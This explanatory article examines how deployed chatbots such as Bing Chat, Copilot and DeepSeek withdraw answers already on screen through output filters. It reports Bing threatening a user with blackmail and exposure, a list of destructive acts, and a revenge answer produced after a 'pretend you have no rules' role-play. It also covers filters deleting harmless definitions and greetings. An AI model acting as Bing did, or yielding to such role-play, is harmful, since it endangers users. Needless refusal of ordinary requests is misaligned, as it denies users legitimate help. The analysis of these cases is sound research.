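# Mid-Stream Retraction of Displayed Answers in Deployed Chatbots

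## How a chatbot can take back text it has already shown

Mid-stream retraction is the removal or replacement of answer text that a chatbot has already displayed. For example, a user asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. The chatbot displays a sentence about bleach, then one about ammonia and the toxic gas the two produce together. While the user is still reading the second sentence, the whole answer disappears and a line such as "Sorry, I can't help with that. Shall we talk about something else?" replaces it. The best-known cases involve Microsoft's Bing Chat and Copilot and the app of the Chinese company DeepSeek. The usual cause is a filter, separate from the language model, that checks the answer and flags it after the text has begun to appear.

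### Why answers arrive in pieces

A language model generates its answer one token at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of a word, and the model computes each one from the question and the answer so far. Microsoft's *Performance and latency*, a guide for developers who use OpenAI's models through the Azure cloud, compares this to a program loop with one pass per token, and notes that for most models generating the answer is the slowest step of a request.

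The operator can send an answer all at once after the model has finished generating it, or stream it, which means sending it to the user's screen piece by piece while the model is still generating. OpenAI's programming interface (API, through which other companies' software calls the model) sends the whole answer at once by default, according to OpenAI's streaming guide. In the guide's streaming example, the words of a short joke ("Why", "don't", "scientists", "trust", "atoms") arrive in separate messages. Pieces can also be smaller or larger than a word. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) recorded the traffic between a browser and five Chinese chatbots: DeepSeek, Baidu-Chat, ByteDance's Doubao, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen. Kimi's server sent the word "Opium" in two pieces, while Qwen's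 sent two words in one piece.

Streaming shortens the wait for the first word of an answer, though the last word arrives no sooner, as Microsoft points out. OpenAI's *Latency optimization* calls streaming the "single most effective approach" to making users wait less, because it cuts the wait to a second or less and users can read along from there.

When a chatbot streams an answer, the operator publishes the beginning before the model has generated the rest. A sentence that looks harmless after six words may look harmful after twelve, and OpenAI warns developers that partial answers are harder to moderate than whole ones. Developers can request moderation scores from OpenAI along with an answer, but the scores come only once the full output is available. An app that streams the text and relies on those scores will have shown the whole answer before it can detect a problem.

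### One question on its way through the system

The question about household cleaners can meet an obstacle at several points between the user's keyboard and the user's screen.

The user's question first goes to the input filter, a check outside the model that can block it before an answer begins. On Azure, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, this filter uses classification models to detect hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm and rate their severity on four levels. If the question exceeds the permitted level, the request fails with an error, and the app usually shows an error message or a stock sentence instead of an answer. The cleaning question would probably pass, since it is plainly about safety at home.

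Some operators start generating an answer before the input filter has finished. OpenAI recommends starting the check and the answer together and cancelling the answer if the question fails the check, so that most harmless questions are not delayed. Whether the user notices a cancellation depends on whether the app held back the first words until the check finished.

Many chatbots next run an optional web search and pass the results to the model, and a question can be blocked at this stage too. Ablove and colleagues found that Baidu-Chat sometimes stopped after announcing its search terms but before sending any results. DeepSeek, Kimi and Baidu-Chat also blocked some questions after the results had reached the browser but before the answer began. A user watching the search on screen may see it end in an error or a refusal.

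Then the served model, meaning the trained model as the operator runs it with its own instructions, settings and search results, starts to write. No outside software blocks anything at this point, but the model may write that it cannot help. This is an aligned refusal, which results from the model's training and not from an outside filter. The rest of the system handles it like any other text. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, accordingly lists these refusals as "standard text responses".

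As the model generates text, an output filter outside the model checks it and can stop or withdraw the answer. Operators need this second check because, as Ablove and colleagues observe, a model can produce objectionable material in reply to a question that looks benign. In the cleaning example, the trouble would start with the sentence about toxic gas, which did not exist when the input filter checked the question.

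An operator can run this filter before or after the text reaches the user. OpenAI describes the first arrangement, in which the model streams to the company's own server, which checks the text a chunk at a time and sends each chunk to the user only after checking it. In the second, the text appears on the screen immediately and the filter checks it while the user is reading. A retraction can follow in both. In the first arrangement, the app would erase earlier passages that had passed the filter because a later passage did not.

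The filter can also be down or too slow, in which case Microsoft lets the answer through unfiltered and attaches an error note for the developer. The user sees an ordinary answer, so a fully displayed answer is weak evidence that a filter approved it.

All five Chinese services delivered their answers through server-sent events, a web format in which the server keeps one connection open and sends a series of small messages over it. The last message normally includes a label giving the reason the answer ended. In the recordings by Ablove and colleagues, an ordinary DeepSeek answer ended with the label "stop" and a blocked one with "content_filter". Microsoft uses the same two labels. The app receives these labels along with the text but does not have to display them.

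The last stage is display, where the web page or app turns the messages into readable text. What the user can read may differ widely from what the server sent. When Baidu-Chat blocked an answer, its server still delivered the complete text, but the page showed only part of it, sometimes just a word or two. A script running in the browser can also supply the replacement sentence, as it did with Baidu-Chat's "Let's talk about a different topic." Software commonly uses stock phrases like this to save work, and OpenAI lists refusal messages among the outputs that developers may as well write in advance instead of generating with a model.

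### Why the model cannot delete its own words

A model generates text by appending one token at a time, and it cannot remove tokens it has already added. It can write "please disregard the above", but the original passage stays on the screen above that request. Even if a model had a special symbol for "discard this", other software would have to recognise the symbol and clear the screen.

The channel to the user is also one-way in many products. OpenAI's guide lists two dozen types of message that a stream can contain, including ones that add text, close a passage, report an error or announce the use of a tool. None removes text, so a developer who wants an answer to disappear has to program the app to remove it. Other operators include a removal instruction in their own protocol. After some of Kimi's searches, Ablove and colleagues saw the server send a message of the type "remove" that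 referred to the search, followed by a filter error. In both designs, the text has already reached the user's device, and removing it means changing what the page or app displays.

The company that runs a chatbot app decides whether a displayed answer disappears, and companies decide differently. In *'finish_reason': 'SAFETY'*, a thread on Google's developer forum from the time of the Gemini 1.5 models, a developer asked what to show users when a safety stop cuts an answer short. One forum member, giving an opinion and not an official statement, replied that the app could erase everything and say that it cannot answer, which they said Google's own Gemini app usually does. It could also leave the partial text in place and say that it can't say more, or clear the screen and start again with different instructions or another model. Microsoft gives no general rule for the partial text and calls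 the matter "application specific".

When one of Anthropic's classifiers stops an answer partway through, the company's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to treat the partial output as incomplete and discard it. An app that has been streaming the answer to the screen and follows this advice literally will retract text the user has already seen, although Anthropic's server has only stopped sending. The same guide says developers can avoid this by naming a second model to take over when the classifier stops the first. In a streamed answer, the second model continues from the partial text on the same connection, and everything the user has received remains valid. The same classifier decision can therefore lead to an empty screen, a fragment or a complete answer, depending on how the developer has set up the app.

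### Four events that look alike

Users tend to describe all of the following as the chatbot refusing, or censoring itself.

| Event | What happened | Usual sign on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Block before any answer | A filter stopped the request at the input or search stage | An error or stock sentence, with no answer text before it |
| Aligned refusal | The model wrote a refusal | A refusal that arrives like any other answer and stays |
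| Halt | An output filter stopped the answer and the app left the partial text alone | An answer that breaks off, perhaps with a notice |
| Retraction | The app removed or replaced text already on display | Readable text that vanishes, usually with a stock sentence in its place |

Developers can often tell these cases apart. In Anthropic's interface, a question that fails the input checks returns an error code, a classifier that interrupts streaming produces the stop reason "refusal", and a refusal by the model is plain text with neither. But according to Google's *Safety settings*, a blocked question and a blocked answer both make the request fail with the same class of error, and Google returns none of the blocked content. A developer who relies on that error code alone cannot tell whether the model wrote anything, and the app's user has even less information.

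The sign in the right-hand column is therefore a clue to the cause but seldom proof of it. For example, a refusal may appear at once, with nothing before it, because an input filter stopped the question, the model declined, or an output filter caught the answer before any of it reached the screen. DeepSeek's page showed input blocks without any warning or pop-up, and Ablove and colleagues had to check the network traffic to distinguish them from output blocks and aligned refusals.

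The wording of a refusal also does not establish whether a filter or the model wrote it. In the same study, the models' own aligned refusals were formulaic too, with each service repeating one or two set phrases exactly. When Doubao's output filter stopped an answer, the sentence "Sorry, I can't answer your question" arrived in the stream and looked like part of the reply. The only hint that the model had not written it was a pop-up suggesting a change of subject.

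An answer can also break off for innocent reasons, such as a dropped connection or the model reaching a length limit, which Microsoft labels separately as "length". Unless the app displays a notice, readers have little evidence of the cause beyond whether the break falls at a sensitive point.

Retraction is the clearest evidence that the model wrote an answer, because the user has seen some of it. It is less clear which check caused the retraction. The output filter is the likely one, but an operator could run its input filter alongside the answer, as OpenAI suggests, and display text without waiting for the result. The answer could then be withdrawn because of the question. Users can also miss a retraction. If the text appears only briefly and the user looks up late, they see only a stock sentence, just as they would if the answer had been blocked before any of it was displayed. The automated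 browser that Ablove and colleagues used to save what each chatbot displayed also missed answers that appeared and were then replaced by an error message, which was one reason the researchers also recorded the network traffic.

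## Bing Chat and Copilot: answers deleted after users had read them

Microsoft built Bing Chat into its search engine in February 2023. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), a document about the product's safeguards, describes a system that sent the user's message, the recent conversation and the top search results to OpenAI's GPT-4 model. Microsoft first offered the chatbot to people on a waiting list. Within days, some of them were posting conversations in which it insulted them, professed love for them or called itself Sydney. Many of those messages stayed on the screen, but a few disappeared while the user was reading them. Outsiders know about the deleted messages only from what those users saved or remembered.

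### Kevin Roose and the "shadow self"

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, chatted with Bing for two hours on the evening of Tuesday 14 February 2023, and the paper published a transcript that Thursday, according to Fox News. Roose asked whether Bing had a "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the parts of themselves that people suppress. Fox News reported that Bing replied that if it had one, it would feel tired of being confined to chat mode.

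The conversation then turned to what a shadow self might do. According to a note in the Times transcript, Bing displayed a list of destructive acts, and a different message then replaced it. The note matters because anyone who copied the conversation afterwards would have found only the replacement.

Roose had steered the chatbot a long way by then. Firstpost's *AI Turns Bond Villain* quotes his summary of one shadow-self answer, in which Bing spoke of engineering a deadly virus and getting an engineer to hand over nuclear access codes. According to the summary, Bing would want to do these things if it could do anything, "no matter how extreme", to satisfy its shadow self. The answer therefore depended on supposing that Bing had a hidden self and that nothing restrained it, but retellings tended to drop both conditions. Firstpost's headline says the bot wants to make a virus and steal launch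 codes, and Fox News likewise writes of a desire to steal the codes.

Roose did not invite everything that disturbed him, though. WHYY's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'* reports that when he changed the subject and asked for help buying a rake, Bing gave him a detailed list of things to consider and then went back to telling him "I just want to love you". Fortune (2023) adds that Bing told Roose his spouse didn't love him. These messages survived for journalists to quote, which is roughly what one would expect from a filter built around categories of harm. Microsoft's document gives violence, hateful speech and text about illegal activities as examples of problematic output. Those categories cover the list of destructive acts that Roose had more or less asked for, but the document doesn't mention unwanted affection.

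### Seth Lazar's screen recording

On 16 February, Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, posted a video on Twitter with the caption "Watch as Sydney/Bing threatens me then deletes its message". My Modern Met reproduces the dated post. TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter* quotes some of the deleted threats: "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you". Bing then said it could expose and ruin him.

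This is the best record of the deletion itself from that month, since a viewer can watch the text appear and vanish. How the conversation reached that point is less clear. The AI Incident Database (2023), a public collection of reports of AI systems causing or nearly causing harm, preserves the text of Lazar's posts, but the posts include neither his prompts nor the sentence that replaced the threats.

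The only clue to whether Lazar steered Bing comes from a second post, about a different exchange, in which he wrote that Bing had threatened to kill him "for exposing its plans" to Roose. Bing is unlikely to have mentioned Roose unless Lazar or a search result had done so first, so Lazar had probably been discussing the Times story with it. We still don't know what he typed before the blackmail threats, so we can't tell from the recording whether he provoked them or asked for them.

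Lazar and TIME both write that Bing deleted its own messages. A model cannot clear the screen itself, but this wording suggests that the chatbot had second thoughts or was hiding evidence. Lazar wrote that the danger lay in people using such systems for mass manipulation, and he was not arguing that Bing had secret intentions.

### Answers that nobody managed to save

Bing deleted one of its answers before Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, could record it. He had been asking about Marvin von Hagen, a student in Germany who had published what looked like the chatbot's confidential rules. Bing replied that it had no desire or ability to take revenge, and that this would be true even without its rules. Thompson then told it to pretend to be Sydney, who had no rules to follow, and to say how it would retaliate.

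Thompson's log of the chat shows only a stock reply to this, "I don't know how to discuss this topic", followed by a pointer to bing.com. Thompson says the log is wrong because Bing had written several paragraphs about ways to take revenge on von Hagen, which disappeared before he could take a screenshot. He then asked Bing to repeat the answer.

Thompson's two consecutive prompts show the effect of role-play. The model declined with no visible intervention when he asked about revenge without role-play, but when he asked it to play a character with no rules, it wrote the material and other software had to remove it. Roose's questions about a shadow self were similar in form, although he built up to them over a longer conversation.

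Without Thompson's comment, a reader of the log would take the exchange for an ordinary refusal. Semafor's *Microsoft’s new AI didn’t want to talk about the Holocaust* (2023) describes a case with no visible deletion. On 10 February its reporter asked "What was the Holocaust?" and received almost the same sentence Thompson later saw. The reporter tried again in a new browser window and got an answer. If the question was worded the same way both times, a filter that checked only the question should normally have given the same result. It is more likely that the model wrote something different the first time, either a refusal it was trained to give or an answer that an output filter stopped early.

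A Bing user whose story appeared in Dazed described another deletion. The user had insisted that someone called Gertrude von Splonk was the king of Spain. Bing replied angrily, froze for a while and then deleted its previous message. The pause could be the time a filter took to check the message, but a slow server would look the same. When the user asked about the deletion, Bing responded with an emotional outburst. That reply is poor evidence about the cause, because the model that generated it had not carried out the deletion.

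### The restrictions of February 2023

On Wednesday 15 February, the day before the Roose transcript appeared, Microsoft responded publicly to the strange conversations. In a blog post that GeekWire quotes, the company said the problems tended to arise in "long, extended chat sessions of 15 or more questions". In such sessions Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into answers that were unhelpful or in the wrong tone. One of the two reasons Microsoft gave was that very long sessions can confuse the model. WHYY reports that Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft executive, told NPR the company didn't regret releasing the chatbot, because laboratory tests can find only so many problems.

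On Friday 17 February, Microsoft limited users to five questions per session and 50 per day, according to My Modern Met. In a company document, Microsoft describes the session limit as a remedy for "conversational drift", the tendency of long chats to become repetitive, unhelpful or inconsistent with the intended tone.

The five-question limit made a two-hour conversation like Roose's impossible in a single session, but it did not affect what happened to an answer after Bing displayed it. The deletions that Roose and Lazar reported came before the limit, and the limit did not rule out more. Thompson's revenge answer followed a single role-play instruction, which a user could easily give within five questions.

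Reporters also found that Bing now ended conversations when they raised certain subjects. In a test that appeared in the South China Morning Post, a reporter thanked Bing for being cheerful, and Bing suggested follow-up questions, including "How do you feel about being a search engine?" When the reporter clicked that question, Bing answered, "I'm sorry but I prefer not to continue this conversation." Whatever produced the suggestions evidently did not take the restriction into account.

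The name Sydney had a similar effect. Gizmodo's *Sydney, We Barely Knew You* reports that when Davey Alba of Bloomberg asked whether she could call the chatbot Sydney, it replied that it had nothing to tell her about Sydney and said the conversation was over. Bing also abruptly ended a conversation with a Washington Post reporter who used the name, according to the Post's story, which The Day carried as *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*. A Microsoft spokesperson told Gizmodo that Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature based on earlier models, which the company had begun testing more than a year before. The spokesperson said Microsoft was still tuning its techniques, but the company didn't answer Gizmodo's question about what had happened to Sydney.

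These closed conversations differ from retractions because the reporters describe a closing message but no earlier answer that it replaced. One user still suspected that there had been an earlier answer. Freethought Blogs' *I am Sydney* (2023) claims that a filter replaced every response the chatbot produced about itself with a scripted refusal. If so, the filter checked the model's output and replaced it before it reached the screen.

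Freethought Blogs and the South China Morning Post quote the same refusal word for word, which suggests a fixed script. The reply Alba received was worded differently and repeated the name she had used, so the model may have written it. But the fixed sentence could also have come from a check on the user's words or from an instruction telling the model to use it. Microsoft has not confirmed the blogger's explanation.

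### What Microsoft has confirmed about an output filter

Microsoft has confirmed that it ran classifiers on search queries, chat messages and Bing's answers to flag potentially harmful content. It also says it designed additional filters specifically for chat. After flagging something, the system might withhold the generated content, steer the user to a different topic, or send them to ordinary web search.

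The last two closely match the messages users saw. The sentence that replaced Thompson's revenge answer pointed him to bing.com, and Copilot later replaced a deleted answer with an offer to talk about something else. Because of this match, and because the model cannot clear a screen, an output filter is the best explanation for the deletions.

This remains an inference, however. Microsoft's document refers to "not returning generated content", which describes withholding text before it reaches the user, and does not mention removing text the user has already seen. It does not discuss the Roose or Lazar conversations. It also gives no timing for the checks, so a slow input filter could have caused the deletions, especially in Thompson's case, where the instruction to describe revenge without rules was itself suspicious.

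A later edition of Microsoft's document, for what was by then called Copilot in Bing, again describes classifiers that detect harmful content in users' messages and the system's output. Microsoft (2026), a transparency note for individual users of Copilot, lists several input classifiers that check each message, along with the conversation history, before a model answers. It also says that classifiers check generated responses and that these safeguards can fail. Like the 2023 document, it does not mention withdrawing displayed text, and it does not say whether users can see an answer before the output checks finish.

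According to the 2026 note, Copilot may also break off a conversation because of what the user writes, even if Copilot has written nothing objectionable. When classifiers detect signs of suicide or self-harm in the user's message, the system disengages and provides crisis resources such as a helpline number. To the user, this may seem like a sudden change of subject.

### The deleted definition of "gyatt"

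The conversations with Roose, Lazar and Thompson all produced text that a company would want to keep off its website. 404 Media's *Microsoft’s AI Will Delete Its Own Answers Before Your Eyes* describes a much more ordinary case. The article mentions a Copilot button that Microsoft had recently added next to the Windows Start menu, which suggests a date in late 2023 or early 2024.

A Reddit user asked Copilot what "gyatt" means. Copilot explained that the word is slang for excitement, surprise or admiration, that people mostly exclaim it when they see large buttocks, and that it can also be a noun for them. It was adding that someone who uses the word is appreciating "curvaceous features, especially in women" when it stopped mid-sentence. The whole answer disappeared, and Copilot displayed "Hmm…let’s try a different topic" with an apology and a question about what else was on the user's mind.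 According to the article's subheading, Copilot did the same with "badonkadonk", another slang word for buttocks.

The user had asked only about vocabulary, without using role-play or a hypothetical self to steer the conversation, and the answer was much like an entry in a slang dictionary. Deleting it was a false alarm by any ordinary standard, but the cause within Microsoft's system is less clear. A classifier may have mistaken a definition for sexual content, or it may have worked as intended under a policy that was too strict for such questions. The words on the screen when the answer stopped don't reliably identify the trigger either, because a filter that checks text after the app displays it may be reacting to an earlier passage.

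In a 2026 note, Microsoft acknowledges that its filters could cause errors of this kind. It gives the hypothetical example of a system that flags users' messages containing the word "gay" as potentially harmful, which could suppress legitimate content about LGBTQIA+ people. The gyatt case instead involved an answer that Copilot had mostly written. In both cases, the filter may give more weight to a word associated with a sensitive subject than to how the speaker uses it.

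A retraction indicates that some check flagged the exchange, but the gyatt case suggests that checks can flag harmless text too. Even in the more dramatic cases, then, a retraction is weak evidence that the missing text was dangerous. Judging that requires the text itself or a good description of it. People are also far more likely to publish a deleted threat than a deleted definition, so the well-known cases probably make retractions look more sinister than they usually were.

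### How well users captured the deletions

| Case | What the user had asked for | What disappeared | What replaced it | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roose, February 2023 | Hypothetical answers about a "shadow self" | A list of destructive acts | A different message | Published transcript with a note at the deletion |
| Lazar, February 2023 | Prompts missing from his posts | Threats of blackmail, hacking and exposure | Wording missing from his posts | Screen recording |
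| Thompson, February 2023 | Role-play as Sydney without rules | Several paragraphs about revenge | A stock refusal and a pointer to bing.com | Chat log for the prompt and refusal, recollection for the deleted text |
| Reddit user, probably late 2023 or early 2024 | The meaning of a slang word | A definition | An apology and an offer to change the subject | 404 Media's account, which prints the deleted text |

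Only a full transcript, of these kinds of record, shows how far the user steered the conversation. The Times published the whole exchange, so readers can judge Roose's questions for themselves. But where Bing's answer was deleted, the transcript relies on Roose's note, and readers must trust his description of what Bing wrote.

Lazar's screen recording shows the words and their removal without relying on his memory, and it is much harder to fake than a still image, though not impossible. But it shows only the part of the conversation he chose to film and post. A video of the entire chat from the first prompt would be the ideal record.

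A screenshot captures one moment, so it can show the deleted text or the replacement but not the change from one to the other. Anyone who can edit a web page in their browser can also fake a chatbot's answer before taking a screenshot. Newspapers had trouble verifying posted conversations in general. In the story that The Day carried, The Washington Post said it could not independently verify the conversations researchers had put online, including a well-known exchange in which Bing insisted that the year was 2022 and told the user, "You have been a bad user."

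Thompson's account relies on recollection, the weakest kind of record, but it is still good evidence that a long answer disappeared. He wrote down the prompt, the replacement and the general content of the missing answer, and he explained why he had no screenshot. His account also fits the pattern of the Roose and Lazar cases. It is much weaker evidence of what the answer said in detail. The 404 Media case is stronger on that point because the article prints the deleted definition at length, so someone must have captured or copied it before it vanished.

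The wide coverage of these two deletions adds little evidence, because it didn't add a second witness to either. TIME, My Modern Met and the AI Incident Database all rely on Lazar's posts. Fortune, Fox News and Firstpost all rely on Roose, though Firstpost took its account from American Military News rather than directly from him.

The original posts can also disappear. Simon Willison, a software developer who followed the episode closely, compiled a dated list of the posts and articles from those weeks. In *Notes from Bing Chat*, he marks one Twitter post of 16 February, a comment on how manipulative the chatbot was, as "now deleted". Lazar's case depends on the same kind of post. The AI Incident Database has kept his words, but if the video disappeared, they and the press descriptions would be a much weaker record of the deletion.

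## DeepSeek's app: political answers replaced on screen

Reporters could deliberately trigger deletions in DeepSeek's app, whereas the Bing deletions had reached the public as scattered anecdotes. DeepSeek is a startup in Hangzhou, China, and by 27 January 2025 its chatbot was the most downloaded app in Apple's App Store. Within days, several newsrooms had asked it politically sensitive questions. A single factual question often made the app write an answer and then remove it. The reporters usually noted the question, part of the deleted text and the sentence that replaced it.

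### Tiananmen Square and the "Tank Man"

In June 1989, Chinese troops killed hundreds and perhaps thousands of people while suppressing protests in Beijing's Tiananmen Square, and the government censors the subject online. Meyer (2025) reports in the Fortune article *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot* that when users asked DeepSeek's R1 model about the square's historical significance, the app started to type out information about the massacre, then deleted it and displayed "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else." Meyer doesn't give the exact question or its language, but the replacement is in English.

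A Reddit user tested the app on the photograph known as "Tank Man", asking in English, "What famous picture has a man with grocery bags in front of tanks?" PetaPixel's *DeepSeek AI Refuses to Answer Questions About Tiananmen Square ‘Tank Man’ Photo* confirms that the app named the picture, dated it to 5 June 1989 and got as far as "during the Tiananmen…" before the same stock sentence appeared. Tangermann's *I'm Sorry Dave* also covers the user's recording, which shows the answer disappearing.

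This question mentions no place, date or protest, so an input filter that looks for forbidden words would have found little to block. The politically charged words all came from the model. The answer broke off right after "Tiananmen", but as in the "gyatt" case, earlier words such as "Tank Man" could have been the trigger.

Direct questions about the Tiananmen massacre often produced no answer to delete. Ars Technica's *The questions the Chinese government doesn’t want DeepSeek AI to answer* reports that R1 answered "What happened during the Tiananmen Square Massacre" with an apology and an offer to chat about maths, coding and logic problems instead, though it summarised the Boston Massacre in 23 seconds. Radio Free Asia's *How does DeepSeek answer sensitive questions about China?* describes a test by the US-funded broadcaster. Asked in English what significant event occurred on 4 June 1989,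 the app declined, calling itself an assistant designed to be "helpful and harmless". When asked the same question in Chinese, it gave a long reply about learning from history and realising the "Chinese dream" that did not mention the event. A script of stock phrases could hardly have produced that reply, so the model must have written some of the evasions itself.

Global Voices' *Let's talk about something else* (2025) shows only the stock sentence about scope as DeepSeek's reply to a question about the protests, so it is unclear whether any text appeared before it.

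### Is Taiwan a country?

Li (2025) tested the app in Chinese and English for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle in *What questions will China's DeepSeek not answer?* When asked "Is Taiwan a sovereign state?" in Chinese, the app replied that Taiwan had always been an inseparable part of China. When asked in English, it wrote a 662-word analysis that described Taiwan as operating "as an independent state" in practice but lacking wide legal recognition. The app deleted the analysis seconds after completing it and displayed "Let's talk about something else."

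Li then asked about Taiwan's elections, diplomatic ties, political parties and possible conflicts. In Chinese, the app did not answer three of these questions and answered the one about parties with official slogans. In English, it answered each in 630 to 780 words and deleted only the answer about parties, within two seconds. Three of the five long English answers on Taiwanese politics apparently stayed on the screen.

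Radio Free Asia asked the app whether Taiwan was part of China. In English, the app answered with a firm yes, which stayed on screen. In Chinese, it briefly displayed a similar answer, then replaced it with a message saying that it couldn't answer for the time being and suggesting a change of topic. This reverses the pattern that Li's results alone might suggest, in which the model writes freely in English and the filter removes unwanted answers, while in Chinese the model keeps to the official line and the filter has little to remove.

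Two more tests used the question "Is Taiwan a country?" One comes from NBC News' *On DeepSeek, you can watch AI navigate censorship in real time* and the other from an X user whose results appeared in the Daily Dot, an online newspaper.

| Tester | Question | Language | Position in the answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | Is Taiwan a sovereign state? | Chinese | Part of China | Stayed |
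| Li | Is Taiwan a sovereign state? | English | Independent in practice | Deleted |
| Radio Free Asia | Whether Taiwan is part of China | English | Part of China | Stayed |
| Radio Free Asia | Whether Taiwan is part of China | Chinese | Part of China | Deleted |
| NBC News | Is Taiwan a country? | English | Part of China | Stayed |
| X user | Is Taiwan a country? | English | Part of China | Deleted |

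In two of the three deletions, the app removed Beijing's own position. A filter based on opinions should have kept those answers, but one triggered by subjects or particular words might remove them, since an official denunciation of Taiwanese independence has to mention it. But the same position survived three times, so the subject alone didn't determine which answers were deleted.

### Xinjiang, and a greeting to a Taiwanese friend

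The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim minority, and the Chinese government has detained large numbers of them in Xinjiang, a region in north-western China. Meyer reports that when users asked R1 about the suppression of the Uyghurs, it typed out paragraphs about human rights violations and then replaced them with the sentence about its "current scope". He again doesn't give the exact wording or language of the question.

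Li asked about the region's "reeducation camps" in Chinese and English. In Chinese, the app described them as vocational training centres that had wide support. In English, it gave a 677-word answer that used terms such as "mass detention" and "forced assimilation". Two seconds later, it replaced that answer with "Let's talk about something else." An 800-word English answer on Tibet and the Dalai Lama disappeared just as quickly.

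English answers could also follow the official line. When Radio Free Asia asked whether China was responsible for genocide against the Uyghurs, the app called the accusation a "baseless slander". When NBC asked about conditions in Xinjiang and Tibet, the app praised the stability and prosperity there. Neither outlet reports a deletion, so the wording of a question may have affected which account the model gave, and therefore whether the filter intervened.

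Not every critical answer disappeared. Li received about 700 words in English on the dissident artist Ai Weiwei and mentions no deletion. The answer blamed Ai's ban on his criticism of the government. The app also deleted harmless text, as Copilot did with its definition of "gyatt". When NBC asked it to say hi to a user identified as Taiwanese, it displayed "Nǐ hǎo" and some friendly emojis, then replaced them with the sentence about scope.

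### Deletions while the model was still reasoning

R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers a question, and the app can show this reasoning to the user. The user may therefore read several paragraphs before the answer begins.

Ars Technica asked R1 to "propose clandestine methods for funding Tibetan independence protests inside Tibet". Unlike most of the questions above, this was a request for help with something illegal in China. R1 displayed long reasoning and then a detailed answer, which mostly urged the user not to break Chinese and international law. As soon as the answer was complete, the sentence about scope replaced it. Ars Technica doesn't say whether the reasoning disappeared too.

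In another test, the reporter asked a seemingly innocuous question about China's current leader, and a similar message appeared while R1 was still reasoning, before it had started to write an answer. If an output filter caused this, it must have been checking the reasoning as well. Such a filter could block an answer that would itself have passed because of something in the reasoning. But the question could also have triggered an input filter that ran alongside the model and returned its result only after the reasoning had begun.

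Other evidence suggests that the app checked users' questions for the name Xi Jinping. When Li asked questions that mentioned Xi, in either language, the app immediately replied "let's talk about something else". Replacing his name with "China" sometimes produced an answer. NBC's reporters could get no information about him, not even who he is. An input filter is the simplest explanation for these immediate blocks.

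### The same question on a second try

When Ars Technica submitted the Tibet request again in a new chat window, the app gave a full answer and left it on screen. NBC also found that the app might delete its answer to a question one time and answer the same question without trouble another time.

DeepSeek's answers to NBC's question "What is China's 'Great Firewall'?" provide the best clue to why some answers disappear. One answer disappeared after describing the firewall as a comprehensive system of censorship and surveillance, explaining how it blocks websites and mentioning international criticism. Another, which described the firewall as an essential part of China's internet governance and used neither the word "censorship" nor the phrase "international criticism", stayed on screen.

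Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same question can produce quite different answers. Here, the wording of the question stayed the same but the answers varied, so the filter's inconsistent results fit an output filter well. A filter that checked only the question would probably have given the same result each time.

The Tibet request is harder to interpret because Ars Technica doesn't compare the wording of the two answers. The answers may have differed, or the filter may have failed or timed out on the second try. The outcome of a single attempt therefore doesn't show whether DeepSeek permits an answer or has banned the subject.

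None of these newsrooms asked each question dozens of times in both languages, so their results can't show how often deletions happened. Radio Free Asia lost its connection once, just after asking whether Tibet was part of China. It got back in about half an hour later and received an answer, but it could not establish why it had been cut off, so the incident proves little.

### Why DeepSeek would add an outside filter

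DeepSeek did not immediately respond when NBC asked about the deletions. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy replied that "Artificial intelligence is not outside the law" and that China was no exception in managing it. The reply suggests a legal motive but doesn't explain how the app works.

The deleted answers show why training the model would not have been enough. R1 had learned to recite official positions on many subjects, but it still wrote about mass detention in Xinjiang when Li asked in English. Training makes some answers less likely, but users can often get around it by rephrasing a question or posing it as a hypothetical. A filter outside the model can catch answers that training doesn't prevent.

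A company can also update a filter much faster than it can retrain a model. In August 2025, a protest broke out in Jiangyou, a city in Sichuan, over the treatment of a bullied girl. A week later, the US campaign group MRC Free Speech America entered the prompt "Tell me about the protests of 8/4/25 in China", with R1's reasoning mode and web search switched on. According to the group's report, *CCP Censors AI Chabot DeepSeek* (2025), the app wrote a long answer with a timeline and a passage on government censorship, then replaced it with the sentence about scope. The group has a political case to make against DeepSeek, so its result needs independent confirmation, but it published the prompt, the settings and a screen recording.

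R1's training could not have covered a week-old protest, so the details must have come from the web search. No one could have trained the model in advance to avoid that event. DeepSeek might have added Jiangyou to a list of blocked terms, but general references to protests and censorship could equally have triggered an existing filter.

The deletions became known mostly through users outside China, which surprised some specialists. Ron Deibert, director of the Citizen Lab research group at the University of Toronto, told NBC that Chinese apps typically censor users in mainland China and try to avoid censoring those abroad. DeepSeek may have run one filter for everyone because that would be easier than maintaining two versions, but the company hasn't confirmed this.

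### What China's 2023 measures require

The main rules in force during these tests were China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 4 prohibits, among other things, content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, undermines national unity or social stability, or spreads "fake and harmful information". Officials could easily apply these categories to answers about Taiwan, Xinjiang or the 1989 protests.

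Article 9 makes the provider responsible for the model's text as its producer, much as a publisher is responsible for what it prints. A search engine, by contrast, can argue that it only links to other people's pages. Services able to shape public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. If no other law covers a violation, the authorities can issue warnings, order corrections and, if the violation is serious or the provider refuses to correct it, suspend the service.

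Article 14 contains the duty closest to retraction. When providers discover illegal content, they must promptly take measures "such as stopping generation, stopping transmission, and removal". These measures closely match what an output filter can do to a streamed answer. Providers must also correct the problem, for example by further training the model, and report it to the authorities.

But the duty under Article 14 begins when the provider discovers illegal content. The article does not require providers to check every answer, and its only deadline is "promptly". A company could comply by checking each answer in full before showing it, by checking it as it appears and deleting it if necessary, or perhaps by responding quickly to complaints. Deleting answers is therefore one way to carry out the duty, and DeepSeek chose to let users see the text first.

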